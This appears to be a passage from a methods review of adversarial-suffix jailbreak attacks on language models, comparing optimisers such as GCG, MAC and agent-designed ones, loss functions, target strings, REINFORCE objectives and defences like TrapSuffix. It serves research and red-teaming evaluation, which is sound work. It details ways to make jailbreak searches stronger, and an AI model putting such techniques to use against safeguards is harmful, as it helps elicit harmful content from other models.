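An affirmative target may suit some optimisers better than others. Models begin many answers with words such as "Here is", so a search can succeed by finding text that makes this opening natural, which is easier than forcing arbitrary tokens. *Claudini* avoids this problem by using the random-string task from the previous section, in which a 15-token trigger has to force ten random tokens within $10^{17}$ FLOPs. Because the target is random, its wording can't be chosen to help the search, and it has no meaning to exploit.

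The study ran 33 published methods on five models after removing most of their jailbreak-specific parts, such as handwritten templates, refusal penalties and judges. TAO, for example, keeps only TAO-Attack's rule for choosing candidates and combines it with the token-forcing loss.

MAC again did better than GCG, with an average loss of 3.85 against 4.43. The other results agree less well with Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark. The comparison did not include PAL, but GCG++, which comes from the same paper, had an average loss of 6.83, well above GCG's, so it is uncertain whether the changes that distinguish PAL from GCG help in general.

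The gradient also seems to matter more here. The random search from Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark averaged 12.33, and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of triggers, averaged 10.51. The gradient may matter more because random swaps often make a likely opening more likely, but very few bring a model closer to producing a meaningless string. RAL was missing from this test too, and running it on random strings would check this explanation directly.

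The results also do not support judging an optimiser by its family. The continuous methods GBDA and PEZ both averaged above 11, but two newer ones, PGD and ADC, came very close to GCG.

### Tuning the older methods

*Claudini* also tested how much the published settings limit these methods. It tuned 25 of them with Optuna, a program that chooses each new combination of settings based on earlier results. Each method had 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B. *Claudini* then tested the best 12 tuned versions on all five models with new random strings. The table shows the average loss for five of these versions.

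| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B, default | Qwen-2.5-7B, tuned | Five models, default | Five models, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 5.16 | 5.55 | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 4.36 | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 5.32 | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 5.24 | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Tuning lowered GCG's average loss by 1.17, twice the gap between GCG and MAC at default settings. Tuned GCG beats untuned MAC and ties with untuned TAO, so a comparison that tuned only one method could have ranked GCG and MAC in either order. MAC still beats GCG when both are tuned, which is better evidence for MAC's running average than the default results are.

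Nine of the 12 tuned versions improved on average and three got worse. ADC's settings overfitted to Qwen-2.5-7B, the one model used for tuning. Its loss fell sharply on that model but rose on the other four, including from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B. Settings can also overfit to the target strings used for tuning. A variant of I-GCG, the strongest untuned method overall, had a loss of 3.78 on those strings and 4.02 on new ones. Tuning reduced both losses, to 1.70 and 2.45, but roughly tripled the gap between them.

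### Overfitting to one request

A search can also overfit within a single run. The table gives results for the safety classifier from the first section, where each method optimised a trigger on one request before being tested on 40 new ones. The last two rows show methods that AI agents designed for this task.

| Method | Loss on the training request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
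|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent-designed, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent-designed, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

TAO had a lower training loss than I-GCG but also a lower success rate. All three older methods had practically solved the training request, so differences of 0.01 in their training loss mean very little. The agent-designed methods fitted that request less closely but did much better on new requests. Loss on the new requests ranks all five methods in the same order as success rate.

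This does not make TAO a poor search algorithm, since it did minimise the loss on one request, as intended. But that result does not measure how well a universal trigger works. The difference between TAO and I-GCG is also only 12 successes against 19 out of 40 requests.

### Optimisers written by AI agents

Each agent in *Claudini* repeatedly reads the code and results of earlier methods, writes a new optimiser, runs it on a GPU and checks the loss. One run on random strings produced 124 versions. The agents used ordinary subscriptions costing up to $200, but each run also needed five data-centre GPUs.

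Most versions recombined published methods or changed their settings. Access to the older methods mattered a great deal. One agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a best training loss of 0.12 when it could read a library of 33 attacks, but 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Its best method for random strings combines ADC with a gradient adjustment from I-GCG. On new strings, this method's loss averaged 1.85 over the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method.

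The new method leads on average mainly because its losses were much lower on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B its loss was 4.49, worse than the 4.15 of GCG at default settings, even though the agent had used that model during development. Tuned GCG reached 3.05 there, so it would have been the better choice for someone testing a Llama 2 model.

The method did carry over to another task, making Meta-SecAlign-70B output a fixed word. This model is trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The new optimiser succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned older method, even though the agent had developed it without using this model or task. Because the attack only had to produce that word, low loss was nearly the same as success. The result is strong evidence that the new optimiser searches better, but it doesn't show whether it would get more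 complete answers to harmful requests.

Held-out tests matter more when an agent can write a hundred optimisers in one run, because the one with the lowest training loss will have got there partly by luck. An agent that sees only the training loss may also lower it without writing a better optimiser. In the first run against the safety classifier, the lucky seeds and reused triggers mentioned in the previous section cut the training loss from about 1.19 to 0.03, with no matching gain on new requests.

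The test requests also must not be used to choose which version of a method to report. For its comparison on the classifier, *Claudini* picked the version from each run with the highest success rate on the 40 new requests, and reported that same rate. The 75% and 80% are therefore probably somewhat too high, though a lead of about 30 points over I-GCG is unlikely to be due to selection alone. Testing the chosen version once on a third set of requests would give an unbiased figure. An appendix also gives the method reported at 75% a success rate of 40%, without explaining the difference.

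### Several short searches instead of one long one

A tester can also keep the update rule and change how the search allocates its updates. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes BOSS, which divides 500 updates among several searches. It runs GCG ten times for 30 updates each, picks four of the resulting triggers, and continues each for another 50 updates. It then chooses the final trigger from all 14 results.

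They optimised one trigger on 20 requests and tested it on a standard set of 200. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average success rate over three seeds rose from 43.7% with ordinary GCG to 78.7% with BOSS. The method also helped two GCG variants on the same model, raising one from 29.8% to 66.8% and the other from 64.3% to 82.7%. (The first of these is called I-GCG too, but it is a different method from the I-GCG in *Claudini*.)

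The title credits breadth, but BOSS also changes how triggers are chosen. It first discards triggers that reach a low loss on too few of the training requests. It ranks the others by

$$S(t) = 0.45\,\bar{L}(t) + 0.20\,\bar{L}_{\text{hard}}(t)$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the usual average loss and $\bar{L}_{\text{hard}}$ is the average over the half of the requests with the highest losses, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The short searches minimise the ordinary loss, but this score decides which ones continue and which trigger wins. BOSS therefore changes part of the objective along with the search.

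Two partial versions show that the score matters. Using the new criteria only to pick the four triggers gave 55.0%, and using them only for the final choice gave 65.2%. No version makes both choices by average loss, which would show what the short searches achieve alone. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial searches while keeping the total at 500 updates. Average success on seven other models was generally higher with several searches than with one, and often peaked at around ten. This is the best evidence for starting with several searches, though it concerns transferred attacks and not the lowest loss.

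BOSS also cut GCG's search time from 471 to 195 minutes. The paper attributes this to the staged search, but the same number of updates with equal batches should take about the same amount of computation. The saving may have another cause, such as running short searches in parallel. Counting FLOPs for both versions would show whether the staged search reduces computation.

### Choosing a candidate for its future

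Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, who is also the first author of the BOSS paper, looks at a single step of the search. GCG always continues with the candidate that has the lowest loss now, but another candidate might leave more room for improvement later. TACS scores each candidate $t$ by

$$E(t) = L(t) + \beta\,L_{\text{first}}(t) - \gamma\,\Delta(t)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{first}}$ is the loss on the beginning of the target, and $\Delta$ is a gradient-based estimate of how much the next step could improve the trigger. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the two added terms. A further correction penalises candidates that do much better under this score than under a simpler one without $\Delta$.

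With 500 steps and 128 candidates per step, GCG succeeded on 20.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B and TACS on 96.0%. Without the look-ahead term $\Delta$, TACS still succeeded on 80.5%, so about 60 of the 75.5 points gained do not depend on looking ahead. Much of the gain could come from the extra weight on the first part of the target, which changes the loss, but no version of the experiment tests that weighting alone. Both methods also ran for the same number of steps but not the same number of FLOPs, because TACS has to estimate $\Delta$ and train the small classifier used in its correction.

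The two papers report different results for their common baseline. Both test GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 500 steps, 128 candidates per step, 20 training requests, the same 200 test requests and the same judge. BOSS reports a success rate of 43.7% and TACS reports 30.8%. This 13-point gap between runs of nominally the same attack is larger than many published improvements. Differences in prompt format or target length may explain it. Both papers conclude that GCG chooses triggers badly, but they share an author, so neither independently confirms the other.

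### From lower loss to a better attack

Xiao also tracked loss and success during the search. For GCG and one of its variants, the loss continued to fall after about step 350, but the success rate barely moved. TACS did not always have the lowest loss, yet its success rate kept rising. Once two optimisers' success rates have levelled off, the one with the lower loss may be no better as an attack. *Dynamic Target Attack* (2025) warns that the failure described in the first section, a compliant opening followed by a harmless answer, can occur even after thousands of steps.

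The correlation of 0.90 between loss and jailbreak success in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark seems to point the other way. The correlation is computed from the difference $d_i$ between each optimiser's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With $n = 14$, the denominator is 2,730. If the ranking by success swapped every pair of neighbours in the ranking by loss (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the loss would misorder all seven pairs, yet $\rho$ would still be 0.97. If the best optimiser by loss were only fifth by success and the next four each moved up one place, $\rho$ would be 0.96. A correlation of 0.90 allows larger disagreements than either of these.

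A wide range from weak to strong methods can produce a high correlation, as the first section noted. Such a correlation justifies using loss to cut a long list of optimisers to a short one, which avoids generating and judging responses for all of them, but it does not show whether PAL or MAC is better.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured how closely each response matched the target string. This measure had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by loss, compared with 0.90 for jailbreak success. The difference makes sense because the loss measures how likely the target string is, while a harmful answer also depends on what the model writes after it. Both correlations come from the requests used to optimise the triggers, so they don't show that the optimiser with the lower loss would also find the better universal trigger.

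For two close optimisers, then, the tester has to compare the attacks themselves. Both should search on the same requests from the same seeds, and the same judge should score the responses. Ben-Tov and Sharif's published triggers, responses and scores already allow this comparison between PAL and MAC without new searches. If the claim is about universal triggers, the responses must be scored on requests that neither search has used.

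## Comparing losses while the optimiser stays fixed

PAL and MAC minimise the same loss, so a tester can rank them by the value each reaches. Values of two different losses cannot be compared this way because they are not on a common scale. For example, multiplying a loss by ten would multiply every logged value by ten without changing any of GCG's choices, since GCG only compares candidates with one another.

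Scoring both sets of triggers with one of the two losses is no fairer, because it favours the triggers optimised for that loss. The comparison needs a measure that neither loss includes, usually a judge's verdict on the responses. If one of the losses uses a judge, a different judge should give the verdict, because a search can find responses that merely fool the first one.

Identical optimiser settings can also have different effects under different losses. The scale of the loss makes no difference to GCG or MAC, but an optimiser whose steps are proportional to the gradient moves ten times as far when the loss is ten times as large. A loss computed over 500 response tokens also takes more computation per candidate than one computed over 20, so equal step counts don't give equal compute budgets.

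### What the main losses measure

Most losses start from the probabilities the model gives the target tokens. Let $p_j$ be the probability of the $j$-th target token given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. Let $z_j(v)$ be the raw score of token $v$ at that position, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the token-forcing loss of the earlier sections, sums $-\log p_j$ over the target tokens.

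The Carlini-Wagner loss compares each target token $y_j$ with its strongest rival:

$$\sum_j \max\Big(\kappa + \max_{v \neq y_j} z_j(v) - z_j(y_j),\; 0\Big)$$

The difference between two raw scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Ben-Tov and Sharif set the margin $\kappa$ to 5, so a token stops contributing to the loss once it is about 148 times as probable as the most probable alternative. They also give the first token five times the weight of the others.

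Clamped cross-entropy, which comes from *FLRT*, treats a token as solved once its probability passes 60%:

$$\sum_j \max\big(-\log p_j,\; -\log 0.6\big)$$

Making a solved token more probable doesn't lower this loss, so a search can lower it only by making unsolved tokens more probable. The first-token loss drops every term except $-\log p_1$.

A target of three tokens is enough to make these losses disagree. Suppose two triggers lead to the following probabilities:

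| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A, target token | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trigger A, strongest rival | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trigger B, target token | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trigger B, strongest rival | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The complete string has a probability of about 0.08 with either trigger. But if the model always picks the most probable token, it produces the whole string with trigger B and fails at the first token with trigger A.

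| Loss | Trigger A | Trigger B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.51 | 2.53 | A |
| Carlini-Wagner, margin 5 | 11.3 | 13.7 | A |
| Carlini-Wagner, first token weighted five times | 39.6 | 31.0 | B |
| Clamped cross-entropy | 3.32 | 2.53 | B |
| First token only | 2.30 | 0.69 | B |

An optimiser would keep candidate A under two of the losses and candidate B under the other three. Which one is the better jailbreak depends on what the model writes after the opening, and none of the five values measures that.

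Some evidence suggests that the first target token deserves extra weight. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* tracks the loss at several target positions during a GCG run and attributes much of GCG's inefficiency to the first token, which is harder to optimise than later tokens but gets no more weight in the cross-entropy loss. Its method alternates between the first-token loss and the full loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised success on test requests from 19.5% to 39.0% with the same total of 500 steps. The method also adds training requests one by one as the losses fall below set thresholds, so the gain may not come entirely from the change in loss.

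Other losses need more than the probabilities of one string. Distillation uses a second model, the teacher, which is willing to answer harmful requests. The search tries to make the target model's predictions match the teacher's at every position:

$$\sum_j \sum_v q_j(v)\,\log\frac{q_j(v)}{p_j(v)}$$

Here $q_j(v)$ and $p_j(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the target model give to token $v$. Zhu and colleagues point out that forcing a single string is the special case in which the teacher gives probability 1 to each token in that string. They also warn that matching one teacher can be too strict. Suppose the teacher begins with "Here" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. A target model that begins with "Here" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time has a loss of 0.90 at that position, even though both words open a compliant answer.

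Some attacks keep cross-entropy and add a term computed from the model's internals:

$$w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}}$$

One such term raises the attention from the last tokens of the chat template to the trigger, and another steers the activations away from the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif took the weights for these terms from earlier work, using 1 and 100 for the attention term and 0.25 and 0.75 for the activation term. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. They are small, so multiplying them by 100 does not necessarily make the attention term dominate the loss. Raising the average attention by 0.01 would lower the loss by 1, as much as making the whole target string 2.7 times as probable if the cross-entropy is a sum over tokens. Weights chosen for one model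 may therefore be wrong for another.

A judge-based loss needs no target string. The model writes a response, a judge scores its harmfulness, and the search minimises the negative of that score. Of these losses, this one is closest to the outcome a tester cares about, but it gives the search little guidance at the start, because the search can't rank candidates if they all lead to refusals with a score of zero.

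### Loss function and target string

Papers often use "objective" for both the loss function and the target string, although a tester can change either without the other. For example, a tester can change the target string from "Sure, here is" to "Here is" while keeping cross-entropy as the loss, or keep the string and replace cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss. If an experiment changes both at once, the tester can't attribute an improvement to either.

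Loss values aren't comparable across target strings, even when the loss function is the same. If the model gives every target token the same probability, a target of twenty tokens has twice the summed cross-entropy of a target of ten, though the trigger fits both equally well per token. Dividing by length fixes this, but natural and awkward openings still aren't equally hard to force.

A loss can also accept any of several strings. For a set of openings $Y$, Zhu and colleagues minimise

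$$-\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid t)$$

where $p(y \mid t)$ is the probability that the response to a prompt with trigger $t$ begins with $y$. Adding an opening to the set always lowers this number, even if the trigger and the model's behaviour stay exactly the same.

### Two faults in the standard target

Zhu and colleagues identify two faults in the usual target, an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by the request. One is that it is misspecified, because a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that start with it, including those that stop after one sentence or turn into a joke. A search can therefore lower the loss by finding triggers that produce such responses. Their experiment with responses that already began with the target, described in the first section, is direct evidence of this fault.

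They also call the target overconstrained. It prescribes the same wording for every model, so the search has to force an unusual phrase when the model might readily give a harmful answer that begins differently. Better openings for harmful answers address the first fault, and openings the model is already likely to produce address the second.

Their method looks for openings that do both. Uncensored language models, typically safety-trained models that someone has since fine-tuned on harmful data or altered to suppress refusals, write answers to each request. The target model guides the writing so that the wording sounds natural to it, and the program cuts openings of various lengths from these answers. It then places each opening at the start of the target model's response, lets the model complete it 25 times, and records how often a judge counts the result as harmful. It also measures how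 improbable the opening is before any search, as a negative log-likelihood (NLL). The final choice rests on a weighted sum, equivalent to ranking openings by

$$20 \log(\text{success rate after the opening}) - \text{NLL}$$

An opening that is half as likely as its competitor to lead to a harmful answer loses $20 \log 2 \approx 13.9$ points, and it has to start out about a million times as probable to make up for this. The weighting therefore strongly favours openings that lead to complete answers over ones that are easy to force.

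They then ran GCG with the old and new targets for 1,000 steps, with 512 candidates per step and a 20-token trigger. Each success rate is an average over 50 requests, with four runs per request.

| Model | Standard opening | One selected opening | Four selected openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
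| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

Only the target string changes between the first and second columns, and this change accounts for most of the gain on every model. The third column also changes the loss function, which now sums over four openings. This made a clear difference only on Llama-3.1.

The changes in failure types only partly fit the diagnosis. On Llama-3, a single selected opening cut refusals from 45.6% to 23.7% and incomplete answers from 22.1% to 4.1%. On Gemma-2, off-topic or unrealistic answers fell from 67.8% to 35.0%, but refusals rose from 4.0% to 17.0%. On Llama-3.1, off-topic or unrealistic answers rose from 18.1% to 33.0%.

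Doubling the trigger length to 40 tokens is another test, because longer triggers generally reach lower losses. This should help only if a lower loss leads to more harmful answers. With the standard opening, the longer trigger raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 12.8% to 16.4% but lowered it on Gemma-2 from 11.2% to 9.5%. With one selected opening, the rate rose from 54.6% to 69.7% on Llama-3 and from 42.0% to 51.0% on Gemma-2. On Llama-2, however, the longer trigger doubled the success rate even with the standard opening.

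The new targets helped both GCG and a different search method, a version of AutoDAN that builds readable prompts of 200 tokens. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama-3, but only from 51.0% to 59.6% on Llama-3.1.

The same judge selected the openings and scored the attacks, which favours openings that score well because of that judge's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues rescored the responses with three other judges and found similar relative improvements, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Selecting the openings also takes computation that the standard target doesn't need, though only once for each model and request. In a comparison with a fixed compute budget, this computation counts as part of the search.

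### Optimising the judged response

A selected opening is still a stand-in for a harmful answer. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, drop the fixed target and maximise the average reward over the responses that the model gives to a prompt $x$:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y, x)\big]$$

The reward $R$ comes from a judge. If it equals the probability that a response is harmful, the average reward is the overall probability of a harmful response. Improving this objective then always makes the attack stronger, a property called consistency. The standard target lacks this property. In one example, GCG gave Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of starting its response with the target, but the model completed the response harmlessly.

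GCG can't differentiate a judge's score, as the section on interchangeable parts explained. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, gets around this because the gradient of the average reward can be written without the gradient of the judge:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[R] \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y, x)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The program samples some responses and has the judge score them. It then looks for changes to the prompt that make the high-scoring responses more likely. To reduce noise, it compares each response with the average reward of the others. With $K$ sampled responses, the weight of response $i$ is

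$$w_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

and the loss is $-\sum_i w_i \log p(y_i \mid x)$. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so the search makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely. If all three had a reward of zero, all weights would be zero and the search would have no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the comparison value, which makes the search move away from the current responses when all of them are harmless.

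Harmful responses are rare at the start of a search, so the attack doesn't rely on random sampling alone. Each step uses up to four responses: a random one, the one the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, the most likely harmful response found so far, and a seed. The seed can be the usual affirmative opening or a response from an earlier successful attack, possibly on another version of the model. Cross-entropy with a fixed target is the special case in which the attack samples only the affirmative opening and gives it a reward of 1.

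Geisler and colleagues report that the new objective roughly doubles GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B when the attack's other settings are unchanged. The abstract gives a larger gain, from 2% to 50%, for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activations when it begins to produce harmful content. A tester using only the standard target would have considered this defence almost unbreakable.

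Even with unchanged settings, however, the REINFORCE loss takes more computation. During the search, the responses can be up to 128 tokens long. If the program scores every candidate on four responses of that length, and the prompt has 80 tokens, each candidate takes six to eight times as much computation as it would with one 20-token target. Sampling and judging the responses add to this. Part of the gain may also come from the seed, because a response from an earlier successful attack contains information that the generic target lacks. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, selected openings alone quadrupled GCG's success rate on Llama-3, although with different requests and a different judge. A doubling over the generic target therefore doesn't establish that the REINFORCE loss is better than cross-entropy with a good target.

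REINFORCE loss values are also hard to compare within a single run. The program samples new responses at every step, so the loss at step 200 measures something different from the loss at step 100. A tester can't just keep the trigger with the lowest loss and needs another rule, such as keeping the last trigger or the one with the highest reward from the judge.

*Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a judge usable for gradient search in a different way. It first alters the model's own response, usually a refusal, until a judge considers it unsafe, then searches for a prompt that makes the model's output resemble the altered response. The method still has a target, but constructs it during the attack. It uses one judge to guide the search and also reports results from a second, which guards against prompts that succeed only according to the first.

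With 100 iterations, the attack succeeded on an average of 71.9% of requests from one dataset, 23.5 points more than the best existing attack in the comparison. We can't attribute that lead to the objective, because the method also adjusts the whole prompt by gradient steps, whereas GCG swaps tokens in a suffix. Equal iteration counts also don't mean equal compute, since each iteration of this attack can include many smaller steps on the response.

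### Changing one part of a fixed recipe

The cleanest comparison of losses so far is a second experiment by Ben-Tov and Sharif. They kept the optimiser (MAC) and the model (Gemma-3-12B) fixed. Their base recipe used cross-entropy, a 20-token suffix and an ordinary affirmative target, and each variant changed one aspect of it. They ran each variant 45 times, using three seeds for each of 15 harmful requests, and measured the universality of each finished trigger on 100 new requests, as in their test of the template.

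The table lists the variants that concern the loss or the target. The other two variants changed the starting trigger and the prompt template. The control without search, described in the section on budgets, showed that most of the template variant's success came from the template rather than the search.

| Variant | What changes | Median universality compared with the base |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | Function | Slightly lower |
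| Clamped cross-entropy | Function | Lower |
| Added attention term | Function | Slightly lower |
| Added activation term | Function | Slightly higher |
| Target from a jailbroken copy | String | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Probabilities from a jailbroken copy | String and function | More than 1.5 times as high |

Changing the loss function brought no consistent gain. The large improvements came from using answers by a copy of Gemma whose tendency to refuse had been removed by editing its activations. The first variant used the first 20 tokens of the copy's answer to the request as its target. The second used the same kind of answer but replaced cross-entropy with distillation, so the search had to match the copy's probabilities for every possible token. Both exceeded the same threshold, so the new target string probably accounts for most of the improvement in each.

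The ranking of the losses changed when Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised each trigger on ten requests at once. Clamped cross-entropy and the attention term, which were both below the base with one request, reached about 1.5 times the base median, and targets from jailbroken models reached about 2.9 times. A tester who had dropped clamped cross-entropy after the first experiment would have missed its advantage for universal triggers.

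Clamping may help here because ordinary cross-entropy lets a search improve the total without helping the hardest requests. With ten targets of 20 tokens each, raising all 200 tokens from a probability of 0.6 to nearly 1 would lower the total loss by about 102, while a single first token stuck at 0.01 contributes only 4.6. Clamping removes that gain of 102, so the search has to work on the tokens that are still unlikely. With only one training request, the search has no other requests to neglect. This explanation fits the results, but Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't test it, and the experiment with ten requests had only seven seeds.

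Combining changes didn't reliably combine their benefits either. Adding the attention term to the target from the jailbroken copy raised universality with one training request and lowered it with ten, whereas adding it to the base recipe had the opposite effects.

The experiment covers only one model and one optimiser. The weights and margins came from earlier work, so a loss that did badly might improve with tuning. The experiment also measures success on new requests after a search that mostly used one request, so a loss that helped only on that request would show no gain.

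The experiment also included no judge-based loss, so it doesn't contradict the REINFORCE results. Together, the studies suggest that objectives help more when they use information about what the target model is likely to write, as selected openings, answers from a jailbroken copy and sampled responses with judge scores all do. Margins and clamps, which only reweight the probabilities of a generic string, helped less. However, the studies used different models, requests and judges. A direct test would run all of these objectives with one optimiser and an equal number of FLOPs.

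### Lower loss without more jailbreaks

Most attackers minimise the same loss, which a defender can exploit. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model using 100 rare pieces of text, called trap suffixes. The training gives triggers that contain a trap a lower cross-entropy loss than similar triggers without one, and it makes the gradient point towards the traps. It also teaches the model to give a harmless answer, without refusing, when a trap is present. An attacker who follows the loss should end up with either a useless trigger or a successful one that contains a recognisable trap.

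They tested whether a longer search could overcome the defence by running GCG on a defended version of Qwen-2.5-7B. The attacker knew the traps.

| GCG steps | Average loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

Running four times as many steps lowered the loss by a fifth and produced no successes. In another test, Du and colleagues divided each loss by its starting value, and this relative loss fell further on the defended models than on the undefended ones. With the defence, GCG's success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 28% to 0%, but judging robustness by relative loss would make the defended models seem easier to attack.

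The final losses were still fairly high. If 0.952 is an average per token, as is common in attack code, the typical target token has a probability of about 0.39, and a target of ten tokens has a probability below 0.0001. The attack may have failed because GCG never forced the model to produce the target, rather than because the model produced it and then answered harmlessly. A tester could distinguish these explanations by writing the target into the start of the defended model's response, as Zhu and colleagues did with other models. A tester could also try targets from a jailbroken copy, because the defence was trained against particular target answers. The two tests with an informed attacker varied only the attacker's knowledge of the traps and the number of steps, not the targets.

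This study also uses an unusual definition of success, counting a jailbreak only if its trigger can't be traced. A harmful answer to a trigger with a recognisable trap therefore counts as a failure. Five attacks on three models produced 124 harmful answers, 109 of them from traceable triggers. One attack, designed to transfer between models, produced 91 of the 124, but its reported success rate was zero because every trigger contained a trap. The longer GCG runs are less exposed to this problem if the attacker avoided all known traps, as in a related test where none of the final triggers contained one. Before comparing losses on a defended model, a tester should therefore count harmful answers separately from traced triggers.

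### When the familiar loss is at a disadvantage

A defence aimed at one loss can also make any other loss look good. An example comes from a 2023 competition on trojans, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in a model. One team had to find inputs that made the model produce given strings when it always picked the most probable token. They compared GCG with cross-entropy against GCG with a loss called mellowmax. If $\ell_j = -\log p_j$ is the loss on the $j$-th of $H$ target tokens, mellowmax is

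$$\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} e^{\omega \ell_j}\right)$$

Mellowmax is close to the average loss when $\omega$ is small and approaches the loss on the worst token when $\omega$ is large. In the three-token example, both triggers have an average cross-entropy of 0.84 per token, but with $\omega = 1$, mellowmax is 1.40 for trigger A and 0.85 for trigger B, the one that produces the string. Weighting the worst token more heavily makes sense for this task because a single wrong token spoils the output.

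The team tested each loss on 80 strings with four starting points per string, making 320 runs per loss, and stopped every run after 50 steps. Cross-entropy got the model to output the string in fewer than one in eight runs, and mellowmax did so in more than one in five.

But the organisers had trained the model to resist GCG with cross-entropy, and the team pointed out that any unusual loss might have benefited from this. The team also suspected that the task was just hard enough to make improvements look large, since both losses would succeed nearly every time on an easy task and neither would succeed on a very hard one. The team recalled seeing improvements on a Llama 2 model without this training too, but gave no figures.

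Running both losses on a copy of the model without the special training would show how much of mellowmax's gain depends on that training. A third, arbitrarily chosen loss would be a useful control on the trained model. If it also beat cross-entropy, that would be evidence of a gap in the training rather than of an advantage in mellowmax. Even a clear win for mellowmax would only show that it is better at forcing exact strings. A tester would still have to judge the model's full responses to find out whether mellowmax produces more jailbreaks.

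## Separating the parts of attacks that change several things at once

Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that varying one component of a fixed recipe isolates what that component contributes, but the result holds only for that recipe. They tested optimisers with the token-forcing loss and losses with MAC as the optimiser, so their experiments don't show, for example, how PAL would perform with a target from a jailbroken copy. Components that do best in separate tests may work poorly together.

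The alternative is a crossed design, in which the tester runs every compatible pairing of optimiser and loss under the same conditions. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2017, before automated jailbreaks existed, when they combined several objectives with several optimisation methods in attacks on image classifiers. If a new jailbreak attack replaces one optimiser and one loss, there are only four combinations to test, and its designers have usually tested two of them already by comparing the complete attack with the old one.

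### Main effects and interactions

Let $Y_{00}$ be the success rate with the old optimiser and the old loss, $Y_{10}$ the rate with only the optimiser changed, $Y_{01}$ the rate with only the loss changed, and $Y_{11}$ the rate with both changed. The main effect of a part is the average gain from changing it, taken over both versions of the other part:

$$E_{\text{opt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{10}-Y_{00}) + (Y_{11}-Y_{01})\big]$$

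$$E_{\text{loss}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{01}-Y_{00}) + (Y_{11}-Y_{10})\big]$$

The interaction is the amount by which the gain from the new optimiser depends on the loss:

$$I = (Y_{11}-Y_{01}) - (Y_{10}-Y_{00})$$

The interaction measures how much the gain from the new optimiser depends on the loss, which is the same number as how much the gain from the new loss depends on the optimiser. Some textbooks halve this number. A positive interaction means that the two changes together achieve more than the sum of their separate gains, and a negative one means that they achieve less.

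Consider two invented attacks that both raise the success rate from 30% to 58%. The cells for attack A are:

| Attack A | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimiser | 30% | 54% |
| New optimiser | 36% | 58% |

The new optimiser adds 6 points with the old loss and 4 with the new one, so its main effect is 5 points. The new loss adds 24 points with the old optimiser and 22 with the new one, so its main effect is 23 points. The interaction is 4 − 6 = −2 points. Here we can fairly credit the loss with most of the 28-point gain.

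Attack B has the same headline result:

| Attack B | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimiser | 30% | 32% |
| New optimiser | 30% | 58% |

The new optimiser adds nothing with the old loss and 26 points with the new one. The new loss adds 2 points with the old optimiser and 28 with the new one. The interaction is 26 points, nearly the whole 28-point gain, so it would be wrong to credit either part alone. The main effects are 13 points for the optimiser and 15 for the loss. They look like shares of the gain because the two main effects always add up to the total, but neither change produces a gain of 13 or 15 points in any comparison in the table.

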